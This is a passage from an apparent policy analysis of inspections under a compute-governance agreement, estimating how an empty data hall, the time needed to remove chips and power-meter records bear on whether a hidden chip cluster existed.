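An empty hall is also weaker evidence of innocence when the chips can be moved. If inspectors had a 98% chance of recognising a large fixed plant, finding nothing would lower the chance that the report was true from 34% to about 1%. If the owner of a hidden cluster had a 50% chance of removing the chips before inspectors arrived, an empty hall would lower it only to 21%.

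Twenty-four hours may be long enough to remove the chips. A cluster of 8,000 chips fits in 1,000 eight-chip servers, and ten crews that each removed five servers an hour would finish in 20 hours. A suspected council member would have longer, because it would hear about the request before the vote, and the 24 hours start only after the vote. Searching vehicles at the gate helps only if foreign officials get there before the trucks leave.

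The electricity records would be harder to remove. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* puts the demand of 16 H100s at about 26 kilowatts with cooling, so 8,000 would use about 13 megawatts, the demand of nearly 11,000 American homes. Inspectors who found an empty hall could ask for the previous month's meter readings. If demand had stayed near 13 megawatts until the night after the request and then collapsed, the owner would need to explain what had been using the power. If the hall had used only enough power for its lights, the report was probably wrong. A government that controls the power company could falsify the readings, so inspectors would want to compare them with records from before the accusation.
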